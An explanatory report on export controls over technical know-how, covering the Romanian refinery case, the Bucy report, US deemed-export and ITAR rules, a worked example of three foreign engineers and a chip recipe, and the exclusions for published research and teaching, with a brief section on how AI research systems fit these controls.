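# Export Controls on Know-How: Intangible Technology Transfer, Deemed Exports and Published Research

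## What it means to control the export of know-how

An export control is a legal limit on what may leave a country and who abroad may receive it. A government keeps a list of items, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to certain places or people needs a licence first. These lists include weapons and many "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military applications.

Export control lists cover knowledge as well as goods. Export law calls this knowledge "technology", which *Catalogue of Case Studies on Intangible Technology Transfers* (Scott, Peel and colleagues, 2020) defines as the information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. It can be recorded in a blueprint or a training manual, or shared in an email, a lesson or a conversation. Officials use the term "intangible technology transfer" when know-how is transferred without a physical object. The catalogue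 gives the example of carbon fibre, where someone who knows how to make high-quality parts for sports equipment also knows much of what is needed to make missile parts.

### How a control list works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730*, an introduction from the US Commerce Department office that runs the main American export rules, explains how to determine whether an export needs a licence. The exporter looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where most entries consist of technical measurements, and then checks a chart of countries to see whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. Usually it doesn't, because many items are not on the list, others need a licence for only a few countries, and standing exceptions cover many more. Even if the list does not require a licence, one may be needed because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do, and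 almost anything going to an embargoed country such as Cuba needs one.

The Bureau concedes that the length of these rules will intimidate some readers. Its reasonable defence is that a precise threshold lets exporters work out the answer for themselves, while a broad description would leave them waiting for an official's interpretation. This defence is weaker for know-how, because a conversation about lathes can't be measured the way a lathe's accuracy can.

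Computer-controlled machine tools show why governments control the export of information as well as goods. These machines follow a program to cut metal to shape, and a tool good enough for aircraft parts may also be good enough for weapons parts. *Classification Details*, a public copy of the American control list, has an entry for machine tools that cut metals, ceramics or composites and can be numerically controlled. That entry refers to three others, which cover the technology for developing, producing and using such tools. *Classification Details* gives nuclear proliferation as the reason for controlling the technology for using them.

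The factory has at least three things to sell: the machine, the manual, and a week with the engineer who knows how to run it. If the government required an export license only for the machine, a buyer who was refused one could ask for the drawings and build it, or find a used machine and pay the engineer to explain how to get full precision out of it. Controlling only the machine would therefore do little more than delay the buyer. The engineer could also brief a foreign visitor without leaving the United States, and the American "deemed export" rule counts that briefing as an export too.

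### The Romanian refinery

American export controls date from July 1940. Congress expected them to lapse after the war, according to *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies' Corson panel report on secrecy in science, but the Cold War led to the Export Control Act of 1949. A later National Academies study explains that the Act let the executive branch decide which technical data, as well as which products, needed a licence. The Act also exempted those decisions from the usual rules on public participation.

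The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Sixty-second Quarterly Report* (1963) describes licensing decisions on know-how from the last months of 1962. Officials allowed the export of installation manuals for radio receivers going into two Soviet airliners. They refused to let an exporter send Poland the process design and operating instructions for a synthetic rubber plant. They also licensed technical data in 35 cases where American firms wanted to file patents in Eastern Europe or the Soviet Union. The Department admitted that it could hardly put a dollar value on such data, because the eventual price depended on how much training, design work and equipment came with it.

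The same report describes Hydrocarbon Research, a New York engineering firm. In 1959 the firm and its president, Percival C. Keith, contracted to design and build a $17 million refining complex in Romania, after telling the Department that the project would use no restricted American data. Investigators concentrated on one unit, which extracted benzene, toluene and xylenes, chemicals used in aviation fuel, plastics and synthetic rubber. They found that the firm had designed it mainly from the plans, specifications and operating instructions for a similar unit in France. Those papers originated with another American company, which had developed and owned the process. Hydrocarbon's own American engineers had also contributed their know-how. The firm then gave the Romanians the complete plans, which would have let them build the plant again elsewhere.

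Keith accepted responsibility but said he had read the rules differently. The controls applied to "unpublished" data, which he took to mean fundamental secrets. He believed the details he had used were based on well-recognised engineering principles and the technical literature, so he treated them as published and told his staff to do the same.

The Department rejected this reading, and its reasons went a long way:

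- A set of plans that the owner never made generally available is unpublished, even if an engineer could find each detail in a book or work it out.
- American data stay American after they go abroad, and nobody may mix them with unrestricted data for a Soviet-bloc project without permission.
- American technicians who apply their own know-how and experience to such a project abroad need specific authorisation.

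The first point is the central one, and it is still an issue. Keith judged the pieces individually while the Department judged them in combination, and both approaches have some merit. A competent engineer might have reproduced any single page of the French plans, but the Romanians were paying for a combination that somebody had already made to work. The third point is the most ambitious, because it extends the control to what people know.

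In December 1962 the Department barred Keith and the firm from any American trade with the Sino-Soviet bloc or Cuba for five years and put both on three years' probation. Keith also lost nearly all export privileges for six months. For two years, both had to submit the papers for any deal in the rest of the world that involved controlled goods or data. The case is reputed to be the first in which the United States punished a firm for exporting unclassified know-how. The Department claimed only that it was the first case to depend on what the technical-data rules meant. It cited this as one reason for limiting the penalty, and also said it could not clearly prove that the violations were wilful. This account comes from the Department, which brought the case and recorded Keith's side only in summary.

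### The Bucy report

Hydrocarbon showed that the government could punish a transfer of know-how. In the mid-1970s, the Defense Department asked a task force to examine whether know-how deserved more attention than goods. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chip maker Texas Instruments, chaired the group, which drew on four subcommittees for airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy Report.

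The task force's main conclusion was that design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than any other consideration. By know-how it meant "the detail of how to do things", which a company learns slowly and at some expense. The task force thought such detail rarely leaks by accident, though one organisation can deliberately teach it to another. Taking a finished product apart seldom revealed how its maker had designed or manufactured it, so officials needed to consider only what the product let the buyer do.

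The resulting ranking listed 17 channels of transfer by how well each one conveys know-how. The turnkey factory, a complete plant that the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked first. Licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, technical exchanges with continuing contact, and training came next. Engineering documents and consulting ranked somewhat lower. Product sales without detailed operating data were near the bottom, and sales literature and trade exhibits were last. The more effective a channel was, the more active the giver was in it. In the most active relationships, the receiver asks a question, applies the answer, runs into something new and asks again, often for several years.

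Licences appear at three different levels in the ranking, depending on what comes with them. A bare patent licence ranks lowest of the three because it gives permission to make something but no instruction in how to do it. A licence that comes with documents ranks higher, and one that also comes with teachers ranks near the top. The task force concluded that the legal name of a deal was a poor guide to what it would transfer.

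The task force concluded that export officials were spending most of their time on product sales, where the risk was low, and should shift their attention to active transfers. It found that a buyer's promise of peaceful use had some value for goods but none for know-how, since nobody can take knowledge back or confine it to one purpose. It also wanted to deny any technology that would be a revolutionary advance for the receiving country, while tolerating the sale of small improvements the country would soon make anyway. On this view, controls protect a temporary lead, and the task force expected them to do the most good where a technology was changing fast.

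The ranking is expert judgement, and the task force itself called it arbitrary and warned against treating it as exact. Many of the experts worked for firms that sold high-technology products, so the advice to free most product sales suited their employers. But the same advice would have put tighter limits on the licences and joint ventures those firms also sold, and four groups from quite different industries produced nearly the same ranking. The task force also worried about transfers through American consultants working abroad and students from Communist countries at American laboratories. It acknowledged that these people might not know the law applied to them, and that the government might not know the transfers were happening.

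### The main systems today

Four sets of rules come up most often.

The Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology, as well as purely civilian items and some less sensitive military ones. The EAR now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Cremean 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the National Academies date to 1954, are stricter and cover weapons and the technical data behind them. Nuclear know-how has separate rules, known as Part 810. Under these rules, the Department of Energy must authorise transfers of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance, according to its *Part 810 Conference* page. Assistance includes instruction, training and working knowledge, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile, so the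 engineer's week of explanation counts as assistance.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary international agreement. In 1996 it succeeded CoCom, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their export control lists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) counts 42 members. They agree on common lists, most recently in December 2025, and each state implements them under its own law. The members named on the Arrangement's *Control Lists* page include Russia but not China. Additions to the lists need consensus. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI reports that Russia vetoed several, and that a growing number of states and the European Union then adopted those controls on their own.

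### Capabilities that speed up other work

All these systems tie information to a listed item. An official has to decide whether a document or conversation helps somebody develop, produce or use that item. This works tolerably well for a machine tool or a jet engine, but less well for an enabling capability, which speeds up work on many other things.

The idea predates the current interest in AI. In 1976 the Defense Science Board observed that a country that acquires know-how gains a base for many later advances, and it worried about computers in particular. Soviet programmers and managers would gain skills by working with a large commercial computer in Moscow, whatever its owners had promised to use it for. They could later turn to military work, and no inspection of the machine would prevent that.

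AI systems that do research raise the same problem more acutely, because it is hard to say which item on a control list covers their capabilities. Such a system can read the literature, write code, plan experiments and interpret the results, and a user can switch it from battery chemistry to missile guidance by changing the request. AI companies also use these systems to speed up the development of more capable successors.

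Such a system does not fit the Bucy ranking either. As a product on sale to the public, it belongs near the bottom with the other passive channels. But it also answers questions, looks at what went wrong and answers again, which is how the task force described the most effective kind of teaching. A government that follows the advice to worry less about products and more about teachers has to decide whether to treat the system as a product or a teacher. The form of access also matters. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the learned numbers that let the holder run a copy, once someone has downloaded them. A person who uses the model over a network gets only its answers, and the company can cut off the service.

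Governments have been slow to settle any of this. Cremean found that the United States had written few explicit entries for AI on its control lists, although it had identified AI as a high-risk emerging technology, and that its controls fell mostly on hardware. She thinks many controls on AI software would not work. The question has since become practical, with a June 2026 order against foreign access to two of the AI company Anthropic's Claude models.

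The evidence on whether governments can control know-how is uneven. Legal texts establish what a government may forbid, but not whether people comply. Court rulings test those rules against rights such as free speech, though few disputes reach a judge. Licence records, audits and prosecutions show what agencies do and whom they catch, but they miss conversations that nobody noticed. Histories of weapons programmes and laboratory experiments bear on the Bucy report's assumption that people have to teach the important details in person. If written instructions are enough, controlling documents matters far more than the task force supposed. Economists can measure some of what restrictions cost firms and researchers, but the benefits are much harder to measure because they consist of things that did not happen. The attempts in 2025 and 2026 to apply these rules to AI models bear most directly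 on the question, but they are too recent to show much about lasting effects.

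## United States rules: how a conversation or a file becomes an export

Before a company in the United States shows somebody a technical document, it has to check the EAR, the dual-use rules run by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). It first decides whether the information is "technology", whether an entry on the control list covers it, and whether the planned meeting or email would release it. It then works out which country the rules assign the recipient to, and whether a release to that country needs a licence. The company can stop as soon as an answer takes it outside the rules.

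### Which information the rules cover

BIS's definition of technology includes information for installing, maintaining, repairing or refurbishing an item, and a visitor can learn such information by looking at a machine. Information that doesn't meet the definition, such as a company's payroll, is outside the EAR. Published information, the results of fundamental research and ordinary university courses are also outside the EAR under certain conditions.

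The definition of technology is broad enough to cover the service notes for a toaster. Such notes rarely need a licence, because no entry on the control list describes them and they fall into a residual class called EAR99. For items on the list, much of the narrowing comes from the word "required", which limits an entry to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching or exceeding the controlled performance.

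BIS explains this with an imaginary product that needs a licence if it runs at 400 MHz or more. With production methods A, B and C, a manufacturer can make a version that runs at up to 399 MHz. Reaching 400 MHz also takes D and E. Only D and E are "required", so the entry doesn't cover A, B and C, even though nobody could make the controlled product without them. An American firm could therefore teach a foreign customer most of the process without releasing any technology controlled by that entry. This piece-by-piece test is closer to Percival Keith's approach in the Romanian refinery case than to the Commerce Department's, although that dispute was about what counted as published.

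The narrowing works best where an entry sets a numerical threshold. Some entries instead describe an item by its purpose and have no such threshold. For a military aircraft, BIS counts any technology peculiar to making the aircraft military, however trivial. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the rule that set most of the current wording, softens this with the example of a company that modifies a civil aircraft switch for a military aircraft. Only the additional know-how for the modification moves to the stricter military entry, while the know-how common to both switches stays under its original entry.

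BIS's 2015 draft would have defined "peculiarly responsible" much more widely, covering any information used to develop, make or maintain an item unless one of several exceptions applied. Twelve commenters objected that this was confusing and dramatically expanded the controls. BIS agreed and kept the old definition, so the narrow reading is deliberate.

BIS has also long held that an entry controlling technology for the "use" of an item covers information only if it extends to all six of operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. On this reading, teaching a buyer only how to operate a machine tool would fall outside such an entry, unless the entry listed operation separately, as some do.

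### When information has been released

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations, recognises two kinds of release: an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, and an oral or written exchange of such technology or code, in the United States or abroad.

The inspection has to reveal something. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at a machine doesn't necessarily release the know-how for building it, and that theoretical access to a file is not a release. It also changed "gleaned" to "revealed" in its description of what people learn by looking, after a commenter pointed out that nobody can know how much a given viewer can glean. The change is sensible, but I doubt anyone could apply the new word without thinking about the viewer, because a specialist may learn far more from looking at a control panel than a lawyer would.

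A foreign employee who has access to a folder of controlled drawings but has never opened it hasn't received an export, because nothing has been released. Whoever uses a password to open the files causes the release. BIS gives the example of a hacker, who is responsible for the theft when the database owner is an unwitting victim. The person who opens the files needs authorisation even if they didn't know that the contents were controlled. Giving someone a password is a violation only if the giver knows that an unauthorised release would result, but "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability and wilful avoidance of the facts.

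The 2015 draft also listed a third kind of release, in which Americans abroad apply personal knowledge or experience in a way that reveals technology. BIS dropped it as redundant because the provisions on inspections and exchanges already covered such cases. An American technician who explains a controlled process to a foreign customer is therefore still exporting, but repairing the customer's equipment without revealing technology is generally not an export, because the EAR mostly do not regulate services.

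### The deemed-export rule

If a company releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same material to that country.

The deemed-export rule covers source code, the form of a program that programmers write and read, but not object code, the form that a machine runs. An employer can therefore let a foreign employee run a finished program in the office even if showing them the source code would require a licence.

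American citizens, green-card holders and protected individuals, such as refugees and people with asylum, are not foreign persons. Two engineers with Chinese passports and the same job can therefore have different rights to see a document if only one has a green card. An engineer who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR.

BIS can depart from this in doubtful cases. Its *Deemed exports* guidance tells employers to ask BIS when a person's status is uncertain, for instance because of signs of involvement with a missile programme. Officials then look at the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties to decide which country they are more closely connected to. Commenters on the 2015 draft complained that permanent residency in a foreign country can be hard to determine. BIS thought the complaint had merit but postponed addressing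 it.

The latest-passport rule is easy to apply because employers can usually get the answer from documents they already collect for immigration purposes. But it is a rough guide to risk. It misses people who changed citizenship but kept close ties to a former employer, and flags people who left their home country years ago and have no such ties.

Those documents now include a statement about export controls. An employer petitioning for an H-1B skilled-worker visa must attest either that the worker needs no export licence or that the company will obtain one before giving them access, according to the law-firm alert *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* (Upadhyay, 2026). The alert puts the maximum civil fine at more than $374,000 per violation under the EAR and $1.2 million under the ITAR. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

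### Releases abroad and encrypted files

American technology stays under American export rules abroad. If a firm in Germany lawfully receives it and then shows it to an employee from a third country, the firm makes a "deemed reexport" to that employee's country. On its face, the rule would require foreign companies to sort their own staff by nationality to comply with American law.

A foreign firm needs no further permission from BIS to share technology with an employee if the employee's country could receive it without a licence or under an exception. The same applies to regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of close partners, if the release takes place in one of those countries or in the United States. For other regular employees, the firm can rely on a security clearance from its own government or screen them for "substantive contacts" with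 countries under American arms embargoes. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, or a home, a salary or continuing business there. The firm must also have safeguards against diversion and, if it relies on screening, keep records.

Under the express terms of these provisions, nationality does not by itself prohibit access. They apply to entities outside the United States, so a German company that already has authority to hold the technology can clear a Chinese employee by looking at what that person does, while an American company generally has to apply for a licence.

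Sending or storing controlled files is also not an export if the files are unclassified, protected by strong end-to-end encryption and not intentionally stored in an arms-embargoed country. The data must stay encrypted between the sender's security boundary and the recipient's, and no third party may have the means to decrypt it. Each boundary must lie within one country. A company can therefore keep drawings on a server in Ireland without exporting them, as long as the Irish technicians who maintain the server can see only the encrypted form. The rule was a practical concession to cloud storage, and it follows from the idea that know-how is exported when somebody can read it.

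### Military know-how and "defense services"

In the ITAR, "technical data" means information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a military item. According to BIS's 2016 rule, information that the munitions list doesn't specifically name must be "directly related" to a defence article to qualify. Know-how for a component under the EAR doesn't move to the ITAR just because the component is used in a fighter aircraft.

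The ITAR are stricter about nationality. They treat a release in the United States as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The Chinese-born Canadian engineer therefore counts as Chinese as well as Canadian, and *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 opinion article in Just Security, points out that the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals. The ITAR allow approved companies abroad to screen their staff's contacts, much as the EAR do.

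The larger difference is that the ITAR control help given to foreign persons, called a "defense service." This includes assisting or training them in the design, manufacture, repair or use of military items, wherever the help takes place, as well as training foreign forces. An American normally needs State Department approval first, usually through a technical assistance agreement.

Section 124.1 of the ITAR requires approval for a defense service even when the American providing it relies only on public-domain information. Suppose a propulsion engineer uses an open textbook to explain to a foreign missile team why their nozzle keeps cracking. Anyone is free to send the textbook abroad, but choosing the right chapter and applying it to this nozzle is a service. This fits the Bucy task force's view that active teaching transfers more than documents do. A specialist who thinks public facts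 are always safe to discuss can easily miss the boundary.

### Americans who help Chinese chip plants

The EAR also have a few controls on help. In 2016, Section 744.6 restricted what "US persons" could do for foreign missile, chemical-weapon and biological-weapon projects. A rule of 7 October 2022 on advanced computing and chip manufacturing extended Section 744.6 to advanced chip plants in China, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised that rule.

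Under the 2022 rule, a US person needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at a Chinese plant that made certain advanced types. These included logic chips that used non-planar transistors or were made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better, and memory chips that met separate thresholds. Support included delivering or servicing equipment that was not otherwise subject to the EAR. An American engineer would therefore need a licence to repair a Dutch machine at such a plant, even if the machine contained no controlled American content and was otherwise outside the EAR.

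BIS's definition of a US person for this purpose covers citizens and green-card holders anywhere, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese engineer with a green card can see controlled technology in an American laboratory without a deemed-export licence but, as a US person, needs permission to help an advanced chip plant in China.

Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it worked out which plants the rule affected. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research pulled staff out of Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese memory-chip maker. The toolmakers also faced new limits on their equipment and parts, so their withdrawal can't be attributed to the rule on people alone. ASML's instruction is clearer evidence of that rule's effect because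 it divided employees by their status under American law. In October 2023 BIS exempted individuals working for companies based in the United States or close partner countries, unless a Chinese parent owned the company. The rule then mainly affected Americans working for Chinese firms. These early reactions don't show how many people left permanently or how quickly Chinese engineers replaced them.

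### One recipe and three engineers

Suppose a chip company in Oregon hires three engineers in 2026, one each from France, India and China. None has a green card. The company wants to show all three the recipe for a gate-all-around transistor, an advanced design in which the gate that switches the current surrounds the channel. The recipe gives the gases, temperatures and timings for each step.

The recipe is technology because it is information for making an item. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) created list entry 3E905, which covers the technology required to develop or produce chips with this structure. That includes the steps that form the wraparound gate, but it may not include a cleaning step that the company has used for years on older chips. Showing the engineers the gate steps on a screen releases the technology.

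The French and Indian engineers can see the recipe without a licence. The 2024 rule requires a licence to export it to any country, but excludes releases to foreign employees unless their latest citizenship or permanent residency is in Country Group D:1 (countries that raise national-security concerns) or D:5 (countries under US arms embargoes). France and India are in neither group. Both are in A:5, and Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that A:5 countries raise no deemed-export concerns under this rule. The company still has to check that neither engineer is on a restricted-party list. Wilson Sonsini's *Deemed Export License Requirements and Reporting* (2024), a law firm's flowchart of these steps, assumes the employee is not on one.

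China is in both D:1 and D:5, so the company needs a licence for the Chinese engineer. If the engineer had already been an employee on 6 September 2024, a general licence would have covered the recipe and its later versions, but the company would have had to report to BIS, including when the engineer left, voluntarily or not. SIA (2024), the American chip industry's trade association, asked BIS to clarify the duty to report departures.

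The newly hired engineer needs a separate application because BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one person per application. The company must supply the engineer's passport, visa and work permit, and a résumé that covers education, jobs, publications and any military service and explains every gap. It must describe what the engineer will do with the technology, and "for research purposes" is not enough. The form also requires a dollar value, for which BIS accepts a nominal $1.

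The company must apply for a license and keep the recipe from the engineer in the meantime, but it is less clear whether BIS would approve the application. The 2024 rule sets a presumption of denial for exports of this technology to D:1 and D:5 countries. Under the guidelines, BIS will approve a deemed-export application if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions, but it will also consider the policy for the technology concerned. A cautious employer would plan for refusal. The regulations don't show how often BIS approves such applications, so that would have to come from the licensing records.

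Changing the technology changes the result, even for the same three people:

| Technology shown in the United States | French engineer | Indian engineer | Chinese engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate-all-around recipe (3E905) | No licence | No licence | Licence, with refusal likely |
| Older recipe that needs a licence for all three countries, for national-security reasons only, and is eligible for the TSR exception | Exception, with a written assurance | Exception, with a written assurance | Licence |
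| Technology for certain chip-making machines (3E992) | No licence under the China-related control | No licence under the China-related control | No licence under the China-related control |

BIS's *§ 740.6 Technology and software under restriction (TSR)* describes the exception in the middle row, which covers technology going to a broad group of countries that includes France and India but not China. The recipient must first give a written assurance. The last row reflects an exclusion in the eCFR, the official online regulations, which require a licence to send this technology to China but exempt deemed exports, so the company can share it with a Chinese engineer in Oregon but needs a licence to email it to Shanghai.

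Location matters for the other two engineers too. If the Indian engineer sends the gate-all-around recipe to a colleague in Bangalore, that is an ordinary export, and the exclusion for employees does not cover it. The company would need a licence, an exception for countries with equivalent controls, or a general licence for collaborations that had begun by September 2024.

BIS said it treated employees more leniently than shipments because chip companies had trouble hiring and keeping specialists and already had strong commercial reasons to guard their processes. It went further for quantum computing, where more than half of the relevant American degrees go to temporary residents. BIS thought that requiring licences for Chinese and other D:1 or D:5 nationals would be "devastating" to the field, so it issued a general licence covering them and required employers to report on them every year.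 It had no comparable information for metal 3D-printing equipment, and it imposed the deemed-export requirement on those nationals. The treatment of foreign employees therefore depends partly on how much officials know about an industry's workforce, so companies have a good reason to give them that information.

### Technology control plans

The Oregon company now has two engineers who may see the recipe and one who may not, probably in the same building, so it needs a technology control plan: written procedures for who may see what. BIS requires one with every deemed-export application. Just Security lists the elements BIS looks for as management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

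In Oregon this might mean a restricted folder for the wraparound steps, a log of who opens it, and a badge reader on the room where the team discusses those steps. The Chinese engineer could work on the older cleaning and testing steps while the application is pending. Managers would have to check the invitation list before a design review, and someone would have to erase the whiteboard afterwards.

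If BIS grants the licence, the engineer must certify in writing that they understand its terms and won't pass the technology on without authorisation where the rules require it. The company reports once a year on the engineer's visa and job. The licence lasts only while the engineer has a valid visa and work permit. If they get a green card, the company no longer needs a licence, so the reporting ends.

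Just Security argues that companies should match screening to the harm a person could do, with light checks for most staff and close scrutiny for the few with access to the most sensitive material. This is a reasonable way to limit the burden, but the company would still need a licence for the Chinese engineer. Employment law can also make confidential counterintelligence checks difficult. California, for example, requires employers who commission certain background reports to disclose the inquiry and let the employee request a copy.

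A technology control plan works better for files than for conversations. A server can record that a Chinese engineer never opened a restricted folder, and the company can show that record to an inspector. If a colleague explains the crucial step to the engineer over lunch, the law treats that as an export just as if the engineer had opened the file, but the company may never find out about it.

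## What the rules leave free: published information, research and teaching

A technical step that has appeared in a journal is outside the EAR, so a colleague can explain it to a Chinese engineer without making an export under those rules. Separate exclusions cover published information, ordinary teaching and the results of fundamental research, and together they exempt much of what universities do from control.

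### Published information

Unclassified technology or software counts as published under the EAR once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Examples in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* include a subscription anyone may buy, an open library, a trade show open to interested people and a public website. These are only examples, so a new medium qualifies if it meets the general test. The author doesn't need the Bureau's approval.

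The exclusion also covers material that has not yet been published. Authors can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers, as long as they intend to make the material public if the journal accepts it. Without this rule, a paper on a controlled subject might need a licence for every foreign reviewer.

The main reason for the exclusion is practical. The National Academies' Corson panel argued in 1982 that information available in the United States is in practice also available abroad. Licensing it would therefore burden Americans without keeping much from a rival. The Constitution also limits officials' power to stop people from publishing.

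The exclusion for published information doesn't cover some files that a machine can use. BIS still controls a file posted online if it is ready for use in a computer-controlled machine tool or 3D printer to produce a gun's frame or receiver. A book that prints encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code in electronic form, which a computer can use directly, generally isn't.

### How military information becomes public

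The ITAR's counterpart, "public domain", is narrower. *Public domain* in the Code of Federal Regulations lists eight routes, and information must reach the public through one of them to qualify. They include bookshops, libraries, patents and second-class mailing privileges. A conference counts only if it takes place in the United States. Websites are not on the list, so anyone posting military technical data online has to use the route for public release "in any form", which requires approval from the responsible government department.

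It is less clear whether the other routes need approval too. Read literally, the definition puts a book on sale in a shop in the public domain, whether or not anyone approved its release. The Department of State's stricter proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), would require approval before anyone put technical data in a book or presented it at a conference. Data released without approval would stay under the ITAR, and anyone who passed it on knowing that the approval was missing would break the law.

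The Department insisted that the approval requirement was "not new", but the current definition doesn't include the paragraph that would have stated it explicitly. An engineer who had read only the definition might not know to ask about approval before publishing.

Under the EAR, even a publication that breaks a promise can free information from control, whereas on the State Department's reading of the ITAR it can't. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) concerns a scientist whose Department of Energy grant requires clearance before publication. If the scientist publishes without it, the paper is still outside the EAR, although the scientist may face penalties under other laws.

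### Teaching

The EAR exclude information that an academic institution releases by teaching it in a catalogue course or the course's associated teaching laboratory. The exclusion depends on the setting, so a catalogue course can in principle cover quite specific industrial technology. A company's training week for a customer doesn't qualify, even if it teaches the same lessons.

The ITAR test depends on what is taught. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A lecturer can explain why rocket nozzles overheat, but the exclusion does not cover the design details of a particular missile's nozzle. The New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* warns that instruction about items on the munitions list counts as a defense service.

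The Corson panel thought universities had no means of monitoring the movement of people or information, and it opposed limits on who could enrol in a course, even in sensitive fields. The teaching exclusion extends to online courses but not to students in embargoed countries, according to *Export Control Definitions and Commonly Used Phrases* from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County.

### The argument over open laboratories

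The research exclusion goes further than the other two because it frees results that nobody has published or taught yet. It came out of a dispute in the early 1980s about whether the Soviet Union was using American science to catch up militarily.

Some officials thought open laboratories were an easy target. Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defense, complained that scientific exchanges were mostly one-sided and that the Soviets used them in a centrally directed effort to acquire military technology. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to "a gigantic vacuum cleaner, sucking up formulas, patents, blueprints and know-how". He thought the network exploited America's open press, free access to knowledge and academics' dislike of regulation.

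The National Academies recorded these views along with a more structural concern that private companies were paying for a growing share of research with military uses, and that the government could not protect this work through secrecy clauses in its own contracts. The concern is serious because a discovery is just as useful to a rival no matter who paid for it.

The dispute soon affected ordinary scientific meetings. In 1982 the Defense Department learned that Russian and East European visitors would attend an optics symposium in San Diego. Days before the sessions, officials told many speakers that their unclassified talks might violate their contracts or the export rules. Speakers withdrew more than 150 of the 626 papers. Most of these came from government employees or from projects the Department funded, so it could have reviewed them much earlier.

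The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation had already sponsored a study of the problem, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. According to Corson's account in *Physics Today*, his 19-member panel included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense, as well as six current or former university presidents.

The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology and that some losses had damaged national security. But it mainly blamed equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale through other countries. It saw no documented case in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. The lack of documented cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because conversations leave few records, and the panel warned that Soviet agents might still be trying to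 acquire technology this way.

The National Academies report is more persuasive about know-how. It explains that published basic science rarely has a direct military use, while the manufacturing "recipe" that turns science into a product often does. Like the Bucy task force, the panel thought that people learn such know-how by working alongside experts, and seldom from a paper. It was therefore more concerned about a visitor who spent a year on a chip-making project than about a journal article, and it saw universities taking on more projects of this kind.

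Secrecy also harms the country that imposes it. Scientists who can't read each other's work repeat mistakes, and the best students may avoid restricted fields. The panel gave the example of the transistor, which was discussed openly in the early 1950s, helping American electronics and computer firms establish a large lead. It called this approach "security by accomplishment", meaning that a country stays safe by advancing faster than its rivals. One success doesn't prove that this always works, and the approach depends on the open country being able to use its discoveries sooner than others can.

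The panel wanted no restriction on any university research, basic or applied, unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between basic science and application.
- It had direct military uses, or it had both civil and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
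- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some research would meet every condition but not warrant classification. For these "gray areas", the panel would have let a government contract bar nationals of certain countries from working on the project. The agency could also see a manuscript when the publisher did and have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The panel said officials should not use the EAR or the ITAR for gray areas in government-funded university research.

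### NSDD-189

The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) contains the full text of President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. Under the directive, agencies are to leave the results unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and use classification as the means of control where national security requires it. They must consider classification before awarding the money.

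Relying on classification is simpler than the Corson scheme because it leaves no gray area. Classification is also a familiar process, as an AIP article noted at the time, and many campuses would turn down classified projects. A university would at least know what it was agreeing to before the work began.

However, the directive forbids other restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this phrase a loophole. The article reported that the cover memorandum to Cabinet officers stressed agencies' power to control unclassified information under existing laws and did not mention the need for openness. Those laws include those behind the EAR and the ITAR. The directive therefore adopted the panel's general preference for openness but still let officials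 use the export rules in ways the panel had advised against.

The Pentagon later reaffirmed the policy in memos in 2008 and 2010. In the 2010 memo, Under Secretary Carter called classification the "only appropriate mechanism" when research must be controlled for national-security reasons, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### How a project qualifies, and how it loses the exclusion

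Under the EAR, work in science, engineering or mathematics counts as fundamental research if its results would normally be published and shared widely. It generally doesn't count if the researchers have agreed to limits on sharing them, whether to protect a company's secrets or national security. Technology that arises during the work is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the intention is enough, even if no journal accepts the paper. Research at companies can qualify, as can research at universities.

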